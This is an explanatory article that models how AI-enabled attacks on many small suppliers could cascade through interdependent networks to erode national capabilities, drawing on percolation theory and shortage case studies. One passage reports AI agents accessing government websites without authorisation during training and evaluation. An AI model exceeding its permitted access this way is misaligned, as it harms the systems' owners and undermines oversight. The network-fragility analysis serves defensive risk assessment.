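# Cascading failure in interdependent supplier networks as a model for AI-driven attrition

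## The claim that many small attacks could disable a nation

In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one part of a system makes other parts break down. Physicists and engineers study this in power grids and communication networks. Economists study it among firms, where a factory that loses a supplier may stop delivering to its own customers. The concept can now also be used to study attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. If these agents can break into many small firms cheaply, an attacker might gradually weaken a country by targeting the small firms that supply its well-guarded sites instead of the sites themselves. Whether that could work depends at least as much on how firms depend on each other as on AI.

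### A chain of six firms

In a hypothetical country, only one company assembles fire engines. It buys pumps from a pump builder, which buys valves from a valve maker, which buys housings from a moulding firm and springs from a spring maker. The springs sit in water, so to protect them against rust, the spring maker buys coated wire from a shop with nine employees.

In network science, each of these firms is a node, and each regular delivery from one firm to another is a link. Together they make up a supplier network. Goods flow downstream, from the coating shop towards the assembler, and upstream is the opposite direction. An input is essential if a firm cannot produce anything without it. Valves are essential to the pump builder, but floor mats are not essential to the assembler, who can deliver the engine and fit the mats later.

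Suppose an attack stops the coating shop for five weeks, each firm downstream holds one week's stock of the part it buys, and nobody else sells that part. The spring maker runs out after one week, the valve maker after two, the pump builder after three and the assembler after four. If goods move down the chain without delay once the shop reopens, the spring maker loses four weeks of work, the valve maker three, the pump builder two and the assembler one. In this cascade, the chain loses fifteen weeks of work in total, ten of them at firms that nobody attacked. The moulding firm has all the supplies it needs, but it also loses sales because its customer stops buying for three weeks.

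In this example, an outage of less than four weeks would not have reached the assembler, and a second coating shop with spare capacity would have stopped the cascade at the first link. But the assembler is four links away and may not know that the coating shop exists.

Forscey, Bateman and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, call this pattern a chain reaction. They distinguish it from contagion, in which many copies of the same component fail together without needing a chain, and they describe a hybrid in which a contagion sets off several chain reactions. The fear about AI agents is mostly about the hybrid, in which many small firms stop at about the same time and each stoppage starts to spread to other firms.

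### Attrition, espionage and crime

Stopping one coating shop causes only a minor disruption. The larger claim is about attrition, a sustained campaign that repeatedly shuts firms down. The outcome then depends on how fast firms fail compared with how fast they recover.

The idea is older than computer networks. Jones (2025) describes a distinction that the American naval officer J. C. Wylie drew in 1952 from the war in the Pacific. The advance from island to island towards Japan was a sequential strategy, since each step depended on the one before. The submarine campaign against Japanese merchant ships was cumulative, a "collection of lesser actions" that did not depend on one another and eventually sank 55 percent of Japan's tonnage. A defender can break a sequence by winning one battle, but can't stop a cumulative campaign by saving one ship. In a passage reprinted by CIMSEC, a maritime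 security forum, Wylie wrote that small actions pile up until "at some unknown point" their mass may become critical.

The submarine comparison overstates the cyber attacker's advantage in one respect, because a compromised firm, unlike a sunk ship, usually recovers. The attacker therefore has to keep stopping firms just to keep the damage at the same level.

A milder version of the idea has circulated in government for over a decade. Clapper (2015), in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, a statement to Congress by the then head of US intelligence, played down a "Cyber Armageddon" and foresaw a long series of low-to-moderate attacks that would cumulatively harm competitiveness and security. The argument about AI agents goes further and holds that, at some point, the accumulated harm leaves a nation unable to carry out some function.

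Lewis (2018) reserves the word "attack" for the use of cyber tools in violence or coercion to political effect, which excludes both espionage and crime. That definition makes sense for questions of deterrence, but a model of a supplier network should include crime, because the spring maker runs out of wire whether a foreign army or an extortionist stopped the coating shop. The model can leave out espionage, since a firm whose drawings a spy has copied still delivers its goods. The more useful definition of a compromise is a successful attack that stops a firm from delivering for some time.

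Attrition differs from ordinary crime in its persistence and purpose. Crime is already common. Ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, had 7,551 publicly disclosed victims between April 2025 and March 2026, according to a count by the risk-rating company Black Kite that gHale (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Continues to Lead in Ransomware Attacks*. Manufacturers made up 1,660 of them, about 32 a week. But extortionists choose victims who might pay, and they have little reason to keep a paying victim disabled. The distinction would matter less if criminals came to earn their money mainly by halting production, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, sees such a shift in Reuters' running tally of the year's incidents.

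### Who the attackers might be

States are the obvious candidates for a deliberate campaign. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told Congress that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to break into American networks to gather intelligence, make money and create options for future disruption. The last motive matters most here because a state that holds such options can wait for a crisis and use many of them in the same week. Criminals extorting money for themselves would not coordinate their attacks this way.

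Criminals have a weaker motive than states but work faster. Gabbard said ransomware groups were moving to high-volume attacks that are harder to spot and contain. Clapper noted that states and non-state groups within one country often collaborate or use similar tools, so a victim may be unable to tell a state campaign from a crime wave until late.

AI agents acting without instruction are the newest entry on the list, included because many copies of one model could make the same mistake at many firms at once. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported how many organisations the company had informed about incidents of this kind.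 However, unauthorised access is not an outage, and a stray agent has no evident reason to sustain a campaign against a country's suppliers.

### Five premises

The threat argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents make compromises cheap and numerous.
2. Compromised firms stay down long enough for their outages to overlap.
3. Supplier networks turn overlapping outages into much larger losses.
4. Those losses remove a capability, meaning the nation's ability to deliver a stated function at a stated level within a stated time, and not merely output.
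5. Defenders cannot adapt in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it is easier to doubt than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But the premises are probably not independent. For instance, if repair crews are scarce, numerous compromises would also lengthen outages. This kind of dependence raises the joint chance above one in three.

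The claim depends first on attacks being cheap, because expense has protected small firms from determined attackers. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that a small firm no longer has to be a valuable target, since an automated campaign can attack it along with many others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the economic case that attacks at massive scale are profitable even when few attempts succeed. If compromising a firm stayed expensive, attackers would return to a few valuable targets, and defenders could concentrate there. Cheap break-ins alone do not establish the premise, however, because attackers must also halt a firm's deliveries for weeks. Evidence that agents often break in but seldom cause such stoppages would refute it.

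The length of each outage matters because a customer with two suppliers of a part stops only while both are down. Suppose an attacker stops 1,000 firms, spread evenly over a year. If each outage lasts a day, about three firms are down at any moment. If each lasts five weeks, about 96 are. The claim therefore assumes long outages, and records of recovery times can settle whether that is true. The assumption fails if most small firms resume deliveries within days, even if they rely on paper order books and borrowed laptops to do so.

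Under the network premise, an attack on one firm can also stop others. Without it, an attacker would have to directly stop every firm whose loss is meant to hurt the nation. An attacker who could directly stop half of all firms would not need a cascade, so the premise matters only for smaller campaigns, which are also more believable. In the fire-engine chain, the damage spread because the example assumed that stocks were thin and that there was no second coating shop. Data on real firms could show that customers mostly find replacements, in which case joint failures would do little more damage than the same failures one at a time.

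Lost output does not necessarily mean lost capability. A country can lose a good deal of production and still equip its fire brigades if it sends them the remaining pumps first. The losses would then amount only to Clapper's cumulative costs. There is some historical support for this doubt. Wilde, in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, concludes that a decade of Russian cyber attacks on Ukraine, overwhelmingly against civilian infrastructure, achieved no discernible battlefield or political objective and backfired. This is evidence against the premise but does not refute it, because Russia was trying to demoralise leaders and erode popular will, and most of that decade came before capable AI agents. Refuting the premise would require showing, for each function, that even the worst plausible losses leave enough to perform it at the required level.

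The remaining premise concerns adaptation, and it fails wherever firms repair themselves or change suppliers faster than the campaign can grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports analysts' view that fast, high-volume hacking may favour attackers until defenders deploy their own measures at similar scale. That temporary advantage is enough for the attacker only if it lasts longer than warehouse stocks and longer than customers will wait before buying elsewhere. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns of failures that spread across infrastructure faster than people can respond, but shortages of physical parts spread only as fast as stocks run out. The fire-engine assembler had four weeks before its line stopped, which was enough time to look for another source of coated wire if it had been warned.

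### What a simple model can and cannot establish

No past event tests all five premises together, so part of the case has to rest on models. Forscey and colleagues surveyed the record in 2022 and found no single cyber event that came close to rivalling the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. They added that many incidents could have done more damage if a hostile perpetrator had wanted them to.

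Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that the models they review heavily simplify real infrastructure and are meant to show how a system might behave. A precise prediction for a particular system requires its technical details, which add so many parameters that the mechanism becomes hard to see.

Power-grid models illustrate how much forecasts of cascading failure can depend on a modelling choice. In some models, overloaded lines fail one at a time, and the current reroutes after each failure. These models produce blackouts whose sizes roughly follow a power law, with many small ones, fewer large ones and no typical size. Other models remove every overloaded component at once and produce two clusters of blackout sizes with little between them.

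It is safer to use the model to compare networks. A modeller can hold the losses fixed, change one feature of the network, such as the number of suppliers per part, and see whether the network shrinks gradually or collapses. If a structure does badly under several different rules for how failures spread, defenders have reason to look for it among real firms. They still cannot use the model to predict how many firms a given country could lose before being disabled, or when an attack will come.

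### The reference network

Such comparisons can all use the same hypothetical network of 10,000 firms. Every firm needs two essential inputs and has two suppliers for each, either of which could fill the whole order alone. Each firm therefore has four suppliers and, on average, four customers, for a total of 40,000 links. A compromised firm stays down for five weeks on average, like the coating shop. In the simplest version, firms hold no inventory, and both the supply links and the firms the attacker stops are random.

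Forscey and colleagues point out that patient, intelligent opponents can make an improbable sequence of failures nearly certain, so a model that assumes random losses probably understates the damage a well-informed attacker could do. In other ways the plain version of the model overstates the damage, because real firms hold stocks and look for new suppliers.

Even so, the first step of a cascade in this network shows why the number of simultaneous outages matters so much. If 1 percent of firms are down, the chance that both suppliers of a given input are among them is 1 in 10,000. Each firm needs two inputs, so about two of the 9,900 firms that escaped attack have to stop. If 10 percent are down, the chance rises to 1 in 100, and about 179 of the remaining 9,000 firms stop. A tenfold increase in attacked firms therefore causes about a ninetyfold increase in other firms stopping at this first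 step. Those 179 stoppages then lead to more, since each firm has four customers on average. To keep 1,000 firms down when each returns after five weeks, the attacker must stop 200 every week.

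## What counts as losing a national capability

A nation loses a capability when it can no longer deliver a stated function at a stated level within a stated time. For example, if an attacker keeps 1,000 of the reference network's 10,000 firms down, whether the country can still equip its fire brigades depends on which firms have stopped, how many engines the brigades need and how soon they need them.

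### Function, level and time

Suppose the fire-engine assembler builds one engine a week, and the government requires the country to be able to replace ten engines within thirteen weeks of a disaster. When the coating shop closed for five weeks, the assembler lost one week of work. It could still deliver twelve engines in thirteen weeks, so the capability survived, although the chain as a whole lost fifteen weeks of work. If the shop had closed for eight weeks, the assembler would have lost four weeks and delivered nine engines, one too few. Output falls gradually as the outage gets longer, but the capability is lost once the assembler loses more than three weeks of work.

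The point at which a capability counts as lost depends on how the requirement is worded. If the government required thirteen engines, a single lost week would be too much. If it required the ability to put out fires, even a long stoppage might not matter, because fire brigades already own engines that last for years. A threshold set at normal output would count every strike and snowstorm as a lost capability, while one set at a tenth of normal output would hardly ever be crossed. Officials should base the threshold on what people need and set it before a crisis, because afterwards both sides of the argument can change it.

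Lost output, lost GDP and financial damage are easier to measure than lost capability, but they are different things. Output is what firms produce, GDP is the value of a country's production at market prices, and financial damage also includes what victims spend on ransoms and new computers. Any measure in money counts the loss of a £2 spring as £2 until a factory can't ship an engine worth far more because the spring is missing.

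### Closed restaurants and missing blood tubes

In April 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown, British GDP fell by 20.4 percent in a single month, according to International Business Times' *Coronavirus Economy*. Accommodation and food services shrank by 88 percent. Britain could still feed itself because people cooked at home, even though an attacker who reduced output that much would seem to have crippled the country. The 88 percent fall would count as a loss of capability only if the country had stated a need for restaurant meals.

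Some of the other services lost that month were harder to do without. The UK's Office for National Statistics listed education and human health among the largest contributors to a 19.0 percent fall in services. The fall in GDP combines missed lessons and medical care with missed dinners, so nobody can tell from the total which functions suffered.

The opposite case occurred in England in the summer of 2021, when the health service ran short of blood sample tubes. These tubes are such a small part of the economy that the shortfall would hardly register in national output. But NHS England's *Becton Dickinson blood specimen collection* (2021), a letter of 26 August, told general practices to stop all blood tests until 17 September unless they were clinically urgent. Hospitals had to cut their demand by at least 25 percent.

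Whether England lost a capability depends on which function is considered. England could still test patients with suspected sepsis, which the letter listed as urgent, but for about three weeks it could not check on every patient with a long-term illness when the check was due. Officials deliberately gave up those timely checks to protect urgent testing.

The level also has to cover quality, as a later American shortage showed. MedTech Dive reported that a maker of blood culture bottles, which laboratories use to grow bacteria from a patient's blood, could not meet demand in 2024 because its supplier was short of plastic bottles. About half of US laboratories used a system that accepts only that maker's bottles, according to CDC's *Disruptions in Availability of Becton Dickinson (BD) BACTEC™ Blood Culture Bottles* (2024). In a poll reported in *Turning Crisis into Opportunity* (Green, Ryder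 and colleagues, 2025), 129 of 202 respondents said their hospitals had limited blood cultures available.

Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*, studied two hospitals that responded to a shortage by allowing one set of blood culture bottles per patient per day for six months. The hospitals detected about 4.1 bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days, down from 5.8 the year before. Some of the drop probably came from fewer contaminated samples, and the rate recovered only to 4.8 after the restriction ended, so the shortage may not explain all of it. Still, the hospitals probably missed some real infections. Because they kept testing throughout, a count of hospitals able to run the test would have shown no loss.

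### Counting output, people or money

Network models usually measure the share of total output lost, as the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) does for the failure of a single firm. This measure helps identify firms on which much production depends, but it has the same limitation as GDP.

Schueller, Diem and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods*, count people instead. They mapped Austria's pork supply, from farms to supermarkets, as a network of 22,938 business premises and 44,355 supply links serving 116 districts. The data came from animal-trade records, supermarkets and public registers, and they estimated the flows for which they had no data.

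In their simulation, they close one premise at a time. Each customer loses supply in proportion to that premise's share of its deliveries, and the loss moves downstream until it reaches the supermarkets. The researchers then calculate two numbers:

- The critical index is the share of the population living in districts where supply has fallen below 66 percent of normal.
- The volume index is the share of the whole country's supply that has gone missing.

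The volume index measures the share of supply lost, weighted by population. The critical index measures the share of people living in districts where supply has fallen below a threshold. In an example with three districts that hold 30, 50 and 20 percent of the population, a slaughterhouse closes, leaving the first district with its full supply, the second with half and the third with none. The volume index is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45. The critical index is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, because the second and third districts are both below the threshold.

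In the Austrian network, closing the riskiest distribution centre removed 10 percent of the country's pork but left about 20 percent of the population, almost two million people, below the line. Closing a large slaughterhouse removed 6 percent and left nobody below it, because its meat went to many processors and supermarket chains. Only about 30 premises, none of them a farm, could each cause a critical shortage for a sizeable group on its own: some 20 distribution centres, five slaughterhouses and five meat processors.

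This index is closer to a measure of capability, since it specifies a function and a level. But the 66 percent is an assumption, and Schueller and colleagues suggest that nutritional needs or surveys would be a better basis. They also left out inventories, packaging suppliers and shoppers who drive to the next district. People without pork can eat something else, so a critical shortage of pork does not mean that the population can't be fed.

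The larger problem with using the ranking for a campaign against many firms is that each score reflects the closure of only one premises. Suppose four slaughterhouses each provide 10 percent of the pork in every district. Closing any one leaves 90 percent, so its critical index is zero, but closing all four leaves 60 percent, which puts the whole population below the line. A government that protected only the premises with high scores would leave all four unprotected.

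The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up by the insurance industry, rates cyber events by their total cost and by the number of organisations that lose at least £1,000 each. Its five categories range from losses of less than £100 million to more than £5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. A category 5 event must cost more than £5 billion and affect more than 136,000 such organisations, according to IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The cost includes interrupted business, repairs, extortion and effects further along the supply chain. It excludes fines, liability and harm to individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*.

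That last omission matters for blood testing. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for the health service in London, led to cancelled appointments and delayed procedures. The Centre placed the attack in category 2. It placed the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost £1.9 billion, in category 3, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Centre's technical committee, said at the launch event that he would still describe the Synnovis attack as one of the most impactful recent attacks on the UK, because its effects on people went beyond its financial cost.

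The scale can also give a high rating to an event that causes no loss of national capability. If 140,000 organisations lost an average of £37,000 each, the total of about £5.2 billion would be enough for category 5, even if every essential function were still running. The committee generally assesses events that affect multiple organisations, so it might never rate an attrition campaign made up of a thousand separate attacks on small firms unless somebody recognised the attacks as a single campaign.

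The highest incident category used by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a national cyber emergency, requires sustained disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. This definition comes closest to describing the loss of a capability, but it does not specify how long the disruption must last or how far service must fall.

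### What governments know about their lower-tier suppliers

To judge whether a capability is in danger, officials have to trace it back through its suppliers, but in defence they usually can't trace it very far. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the average US defence supply chain has five to six tiers, and the Pentagon can't see beyond the second. In the fire engine example, officials would know the pump builder and the valve maker but not the spring maker or the coating shop. The main contractors generally can't see beyond their direct suppliers.

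GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, explains why. More than 200,000 suppliers contribute to what the Pentagon buys, but the government's main procurement database does not show where the makers of components and materials are located. A separate mapping project covers 732 weapon systems and programmes, but generally only the main contractor and the two tiers below it. The Pentagon had paused the project by March 2025. For one combat aircraft, officials had origin data on the first two tiers for 30,000 of about 40,000 parts, but they estimated that they had such data for less than 10 percent of all the firms that supply components and raw materials for those parts.

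Asking the suppliers has not worked well. The Pentagon's logistics agency approached 63 of them; 37 agreed to take part, but only five had sent complete answers. Contracts do not oblige suppliers to answer, and many don't want to share commercial secrets. Some also fear that reporting a problem will halt production. Some officials believe that suppliers already have the information in their inventory systems and could provide it cheaply, while others expect that requiring it by contract would raise costs considerably. GAO recommended a trial, and the Pentagon agreed.

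The audit was about dependence on foreign suppliers, but the same gap matters for cyber attacks, because an official who doesn't know who makes a part can't know whether a second firm makes it too. Where officials have the data, dependence on few sources is common. Of the 99 materials the Pentagon identified as in shortfall in fiscal year 2023, more than half had no domestic manufacturer.

Better maps are possible. The US Army knows much more about its ammunition suppliers because the Pentagon develops the designs and owns the rights to the data. In Austria, competing firms shared sensitive information for the pork study, a joint project with the agriculture ministry. Each map covers a narrow range of products, which suggests starting with a few functions instead of all 200,000 suppliers.

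### How long a capability can outlast production

After production falls, a country can draw on stocks, import more or reserve what is left for the most important uses. If deliveries no longer cover use, the stock lasts for

weeks of cover = stock ÷ (weekly use − weekly deliveries).

Suppose a health service normally uses 100 boxes of tubes a week and has 200 in store when deliveries fall by half. *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions* (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bottle maker projected a cut of the same size in 2024.

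| Response | Weekly use | Weekly deliveries | Stock lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 50 | 4 weeks |
| Cut use by a quarter | 75 | 50 | 8 weeks |
| Also import 10 boxes a week | 75 | 60 | 13 weeks |
| Cut use by half, without imports | 50 | 50 | Indefinitely |

Small measures help so much because they only have to close the gap between use and deliveries. Cutting use by a quarter doubles the time until the stock runs out. But this works only if enough of the use can be postponed. If 80 of the 100 boxes go to urgent patients, the service can't cut use by a quarter without giving up the function it is trying to protect.

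England used all three methods in 2021. By 16 September, NHS England had secured 9 million tubes from American stocks, which the medicines regulator approved under an exceptional authorisation. General practices could resume testing the next day if they had enough tubes, but hospitals had to keep their demand down until 8 October, six weeks after the August letter. Officials also asked doctors to spread postponed tests over at least eight weeks and told organisations not to restock beyond one week's use. Without these limits, the backlog and hoarding could have caused a second shortage.

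Imports can fill a gap only if someone abroad has supply to spare. In 2024 the bottle maker could not meet demand anywhere in the world, so buying the same bottles from another country was not a general solution. Stockpiles also have to contain the item that is missing. The US National Defense Stockpile holds about 50 types of material, such as titanium, but titanium is of little use during an outage at the only firm that can make it into a part.

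Stocks are less useful against repeated attacks, because firms need time to rebuild them. If a five-week outage uses up five weeks' stock, a producer that can make 10 percent more than its customers use needs 50 weeks to replace it. If an attacker stopped the same producer again after six months, only about half the stock would have been replaced.

In air defence, missile use can be close to zero for years and then rise overnight. An attack on the maker of one small part might stop a factory that builds 40 interceptor missiles a month, leaving the country with a stock of 600. If the country has to fire 20 a night, the stock lasts 30 nights, compared with 32 if the factory were still running, so the attack hardly matters. At two a night, the stock lasts 300 nights instead of 900.

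## How networks that depend on each other collapse

Stocks, imports and rationing can cover a shortage that grows slowly. They are much less useful when a network keeps working despite repeated losses until one more stops nearly all of it. Percolation theory, the study of how much of a network still works after some of its nodes or links are lost, covers both kinds of failure. Networks are interdependent when nodes in one need specific nodes in another to work. The theory's best-known result about such networks is that two of them can collapse suddenly together even when each would shrink gradually on its own.

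### A single random network

Suppose 10,000 nodes have an average of four links each, placed at random. About 98 percent of the nodes then belong to one large cluster, the giant component, in which every node is connected to every other, directly or through other nodes. In percolation, a node counts as working only while it belongs to this cluster. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying assumption that any system must at least be connected as a whole to function.

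If nodes now disappear at random, let p be the fraction that survives, k the average number of links per node at the start, and P the fraction of the original nodes that still work. A node works if it survived and at least one of its links leads to the giant component. In a large random network, the chance that none of them does is exp(−kP), so

P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

*Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) recovers this equation by removing all dependence between networks from a more general model. With k = 4 and half the nodes gone, 40 percent of the original nodes still work, and another 10 percent are intact but cut off.

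The giant component keeps shrinking as more nodes fail, and it vanishes when p falls to 1/k. At that point, each surviving node has one surviving neighbour on average, so paths through the network soon end. With four links per node, this happens once 75 percent of the nodes have failed. The giant component is already close to zero by then, so its size does not jump.

### Adding a second network

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) couples two such networks. One could consist of power stations and the other of the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, which needs that station for electricity. A node works only if it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner works.

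The failures then pass back and forth:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers stop.
2. The loss of those stations cuts others off from the giant component of the power grid. These stop as well, along with their partners.
3. The loss of those computers cuts off more computers, which stop together with the power stations that need them.
4. This continues until a step cuts off nobody new.

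The damage keeps passing back and forth between the two networks because their links differ. A power station may have many neighbours in the grid but depend on a computer that has only one neighbour in its own network.

With four links per node, a single grid that lost 40 percent of its power stations would settle with 53 percent of its nodes working. In the coupled pair, this is only the first step. The working share falls to 43 percent when the computers lose their connections, then to 39, 36 and 34 percent. The losses slow to about 1.4 percentage points per step when around 30 percent still work, then accelerate. After the fourteenth step 11 percent remain, and after the fifteenth no giant component is left. If only 35 percent of the power stations had failed at the start, the cascade would have stopped with 46 percent working.

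There is a quick way to find the end state without following each step. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, note that a node has to be linked to the surviving cluster in both networks. The chance is 1 − exp(−kP) in each, and since the links in one network are independent of those in the other, the two chances multiply:

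P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

To find the collapse point, solve for p and write u for kP. This gives

pk = u ÷ (1 − exp(−u))².

The right-hand side is the amount of surviving network needed to keep a given share working. It has a minimum where exp(u) = 1 + 2u, which is at u = 1.2564, and its value there is 2.4554. If pk is any lower, no share above zero can sustain itself. The pair therefore collapses at p = 2.4554/k, and just before that the working share is 1.2564/k. For a single network, the same steps give u ÷ (1 − exp(−u)), which is lowest at u = 0, so the giant component can shrink all the way to nothing. (The abstract of the preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues prints 2.445, but their derivation gives 2.4554, and Son and colleagues confirm it.)

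With k = 4, the threshold is a surviving fraction of 0.614, or a loss of 38.6 percent. Just before the collapse, 31 percent of the nodes are still working.

| Nodes removed | Working in a single network | Working in each of two coupled networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

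The coupled pair gives some warning before it collapses. Removing the first 20 percent of nodes lowers the share still working by 25 percentage points, while going from 30 to 38 percent removed lowers it by 19. *Multilayer network science* (2025) calls the transition a hybrid because it combines a jump with the kind of steepening that normally precedes a gradual transition. But an observer who saw 37 percent of nodes still working and didn't know the threshold could not tell that removing one more percentage point would cause collapse. In a real network of 10,000 nodes, chance would also shift the collapse point by about one percentage point, because the shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes.

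### Why hubs stop protecting the network

Many networks have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than average. Hubs make a single network very robust against random losses, because most losses hit ordinary nodes and the hubs hold the rest together. In an infinitely large network with enough very large hubs, the giant component survives any random loss short of total. But Artime and colleagues point out that the same network falls apart quickly if an attacker removes the hubs first.

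In a coupled pair, hubs lose most of this advantage even against random losses. A hub's partner in the other network may have only one or two links, and once that partner is cut off, the hub fails too and its many links are lost. For a given average number of links per node, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with few links, which are easy to cut off. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with an average of four links per node, the pairs whose links were spread most unequally among nodes collapsed after the smallest losses.

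Protecting the hubs is not always enough to prevent collapse. In *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010) considered the best case for such a policy, in which the nodes of one network fail strictly in order from least to most connected. A single network with hubs and an average of four links per node would then hold together to the end. Two interdependent networks collapsed after the attacked network lost about 54 percent of its nodes, even though its best-connected nodes were all intact when the cascade began.

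This part of the theory comes closest to the fear about small suppliers. A government can defend its largest firms perfectly and still lose them if each depends on an undefended small firm. But the result assumes that every large firm has exactly one partner and cannot work without it.

### Weaker coupling

Few real systems depend on each other so completely. A power station may have manual controls, and a firm may be able to take orders by telephone when its computers fail. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore let only a fraction of the nodes depend on a partner. When this fraction is large, the networks collapse abruptly. Below a critical value they shrink gradually, although failures still pass back and forth between them.

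Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give a formula for the critical fraction when both networks are random, have the same average number of links k and suffer equal random losses:

critical fraction = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1) ÷ k.

For k = 4 this is exactly one half. The table shows the results for different amounts of coupling. The losses here occur in both networks, so the threshold for full coupling is below 38.6 percent.

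| Nodes that need a partner | Loss in each network at which the giant component vanishes | Type of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | Gradual |
| A quarter | 67% | Gradual |
| Half | 50% | Gradual |
| All | 22% | Abrupt |

Independent nodes help because they keep working as long as they stay connected, even after every dependent node has stopped. If three quarters of the nodes are independent, the network lasts until those nodes alone are too sparse to form a giant component.

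Mixed outcomes also occur between the two extremes. In *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012), the working part of partly coupled networks with hubs first shrank sharply and then declined smoothly to zero. A defender who saw the sharp drop would still have a smaller working network to protect.

### The slow phase before a collapse

In the example with 40 percent of the power stations gone, the cascade nearly stalled before it finished. Close to the threshold, this slow phase, or plateau, can last much longer. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) explains the plateau by treating failures like individuals in a population, where each failure's offspring are the failures it causes in the next step.

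At the threshold, each failure causes one further failure on average, so the number of new failures drifts up and down by chance and the giant component barely changes. Often the failures die out and the network survives. But each failure also weakens the network slightly, so if they continue long enough, each starts to cause more than one other and the collapse accelerates. In an epidemic, by contrast, each infection leaves fewer people to infect, which slows the spread.

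Two results from this analysis matter for large networks:

- The length of the plateau grows with the cube root of the number of nodes, so a network 1,000 times larger has a plateau about ten times as long.
- The chance that an initial shock ends in collapse depends on the cube of the number of nodes it hits, divided by the size of the network. To keep that chance the same in a network 1,000 times larger, the shock has to hit ten times as many nodes, which is only a hundredth of the original share.

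Both apply only to a network that earlier losses have already brought to its threshold. Far from it, a small shock does little.

The plateau is measured in steps, and the length of a step depends on the system. When computers lose contact with one another, a step can take seconds. In the fire-engine chain, each firm held one week's stock, so a plateau of twenty steps would last almost five months. That gives defenders of physical supply chains time to intervene. Each failure during the plateau causes only about one more, so preventing a modest share of the new failures could be enough to end the cascade. But the plateau is hard to recognise, because from outside it looks like a network that has stabilised, with a few last failures still occurring.

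### Local damage and distance

Random networks have no geography, so to include distance, physicists use a lattice, a square grid in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours. They then set a limit on how far away a node's partner can be.

Bashan and colleagues let a node's partner lie anywhere in the other lattice. Any fraction of dependent nodes, however small, then makes the collapse abrupt. When half of the nodes were dependent, the lattices collapsed while about half of the original network was still in the giant component. The collapse is abrupt because the giant component of a single lattice already shrinks extremely steeply near its threshold, so a little feedback is enough to turn the steep fall into a jump.

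Son and colleagues found the opposite when each node's partner was in the same place. They built two lattices on the same set of nodes, deleted links from each at random, and required every working node to belong to one cluster in both. The giant component vanished gradually, and somewhat less sharply than in a single lattice. Coupling therefore does not always produce sudden collapse, which matters because real infrastructure often has short links. But a network that declines gradually can still be fragile. In their lattices with 60 percent of the links left, losing only 4 percent of the nodes was enough to destroy the giant component.

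The two findings are compatible, because the outcome depends on the distance between partners. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes three ranges. If partners are close together, cascades stay local and the decline is gradual. At intermediate distances, a hole opens and spreads. If partners can be anywhere, the whole system fails at once. The outcome also depends on how much the two networks' links overlap. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (Radicchi, 2015) shows that the transition is gradual when most links in the two networks join the same pairs of nodes. Failures then cut off the same nodes in both networks, so there is little new damage to pass back.

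*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the spreading hole starts. The study used a single lattice in which each node depended on another node within a set maximum distance. The network declined gradually when that distance was seven lattice steps or fewer, and collapsed abruptly when it was eight or more. The abrupt collapse began with a slow cascade of failures that thinned out the nodes in one small area. Once enough nodes had failed, the area became a hole that grew outwards, as a droplet does when a vapour condenses. A longer maximum distance made the slow stage last longer but let the hole cross the lattice faster. The hole took longer to cross a larger lattice, but lattice size did not affect the length of the slow stage.

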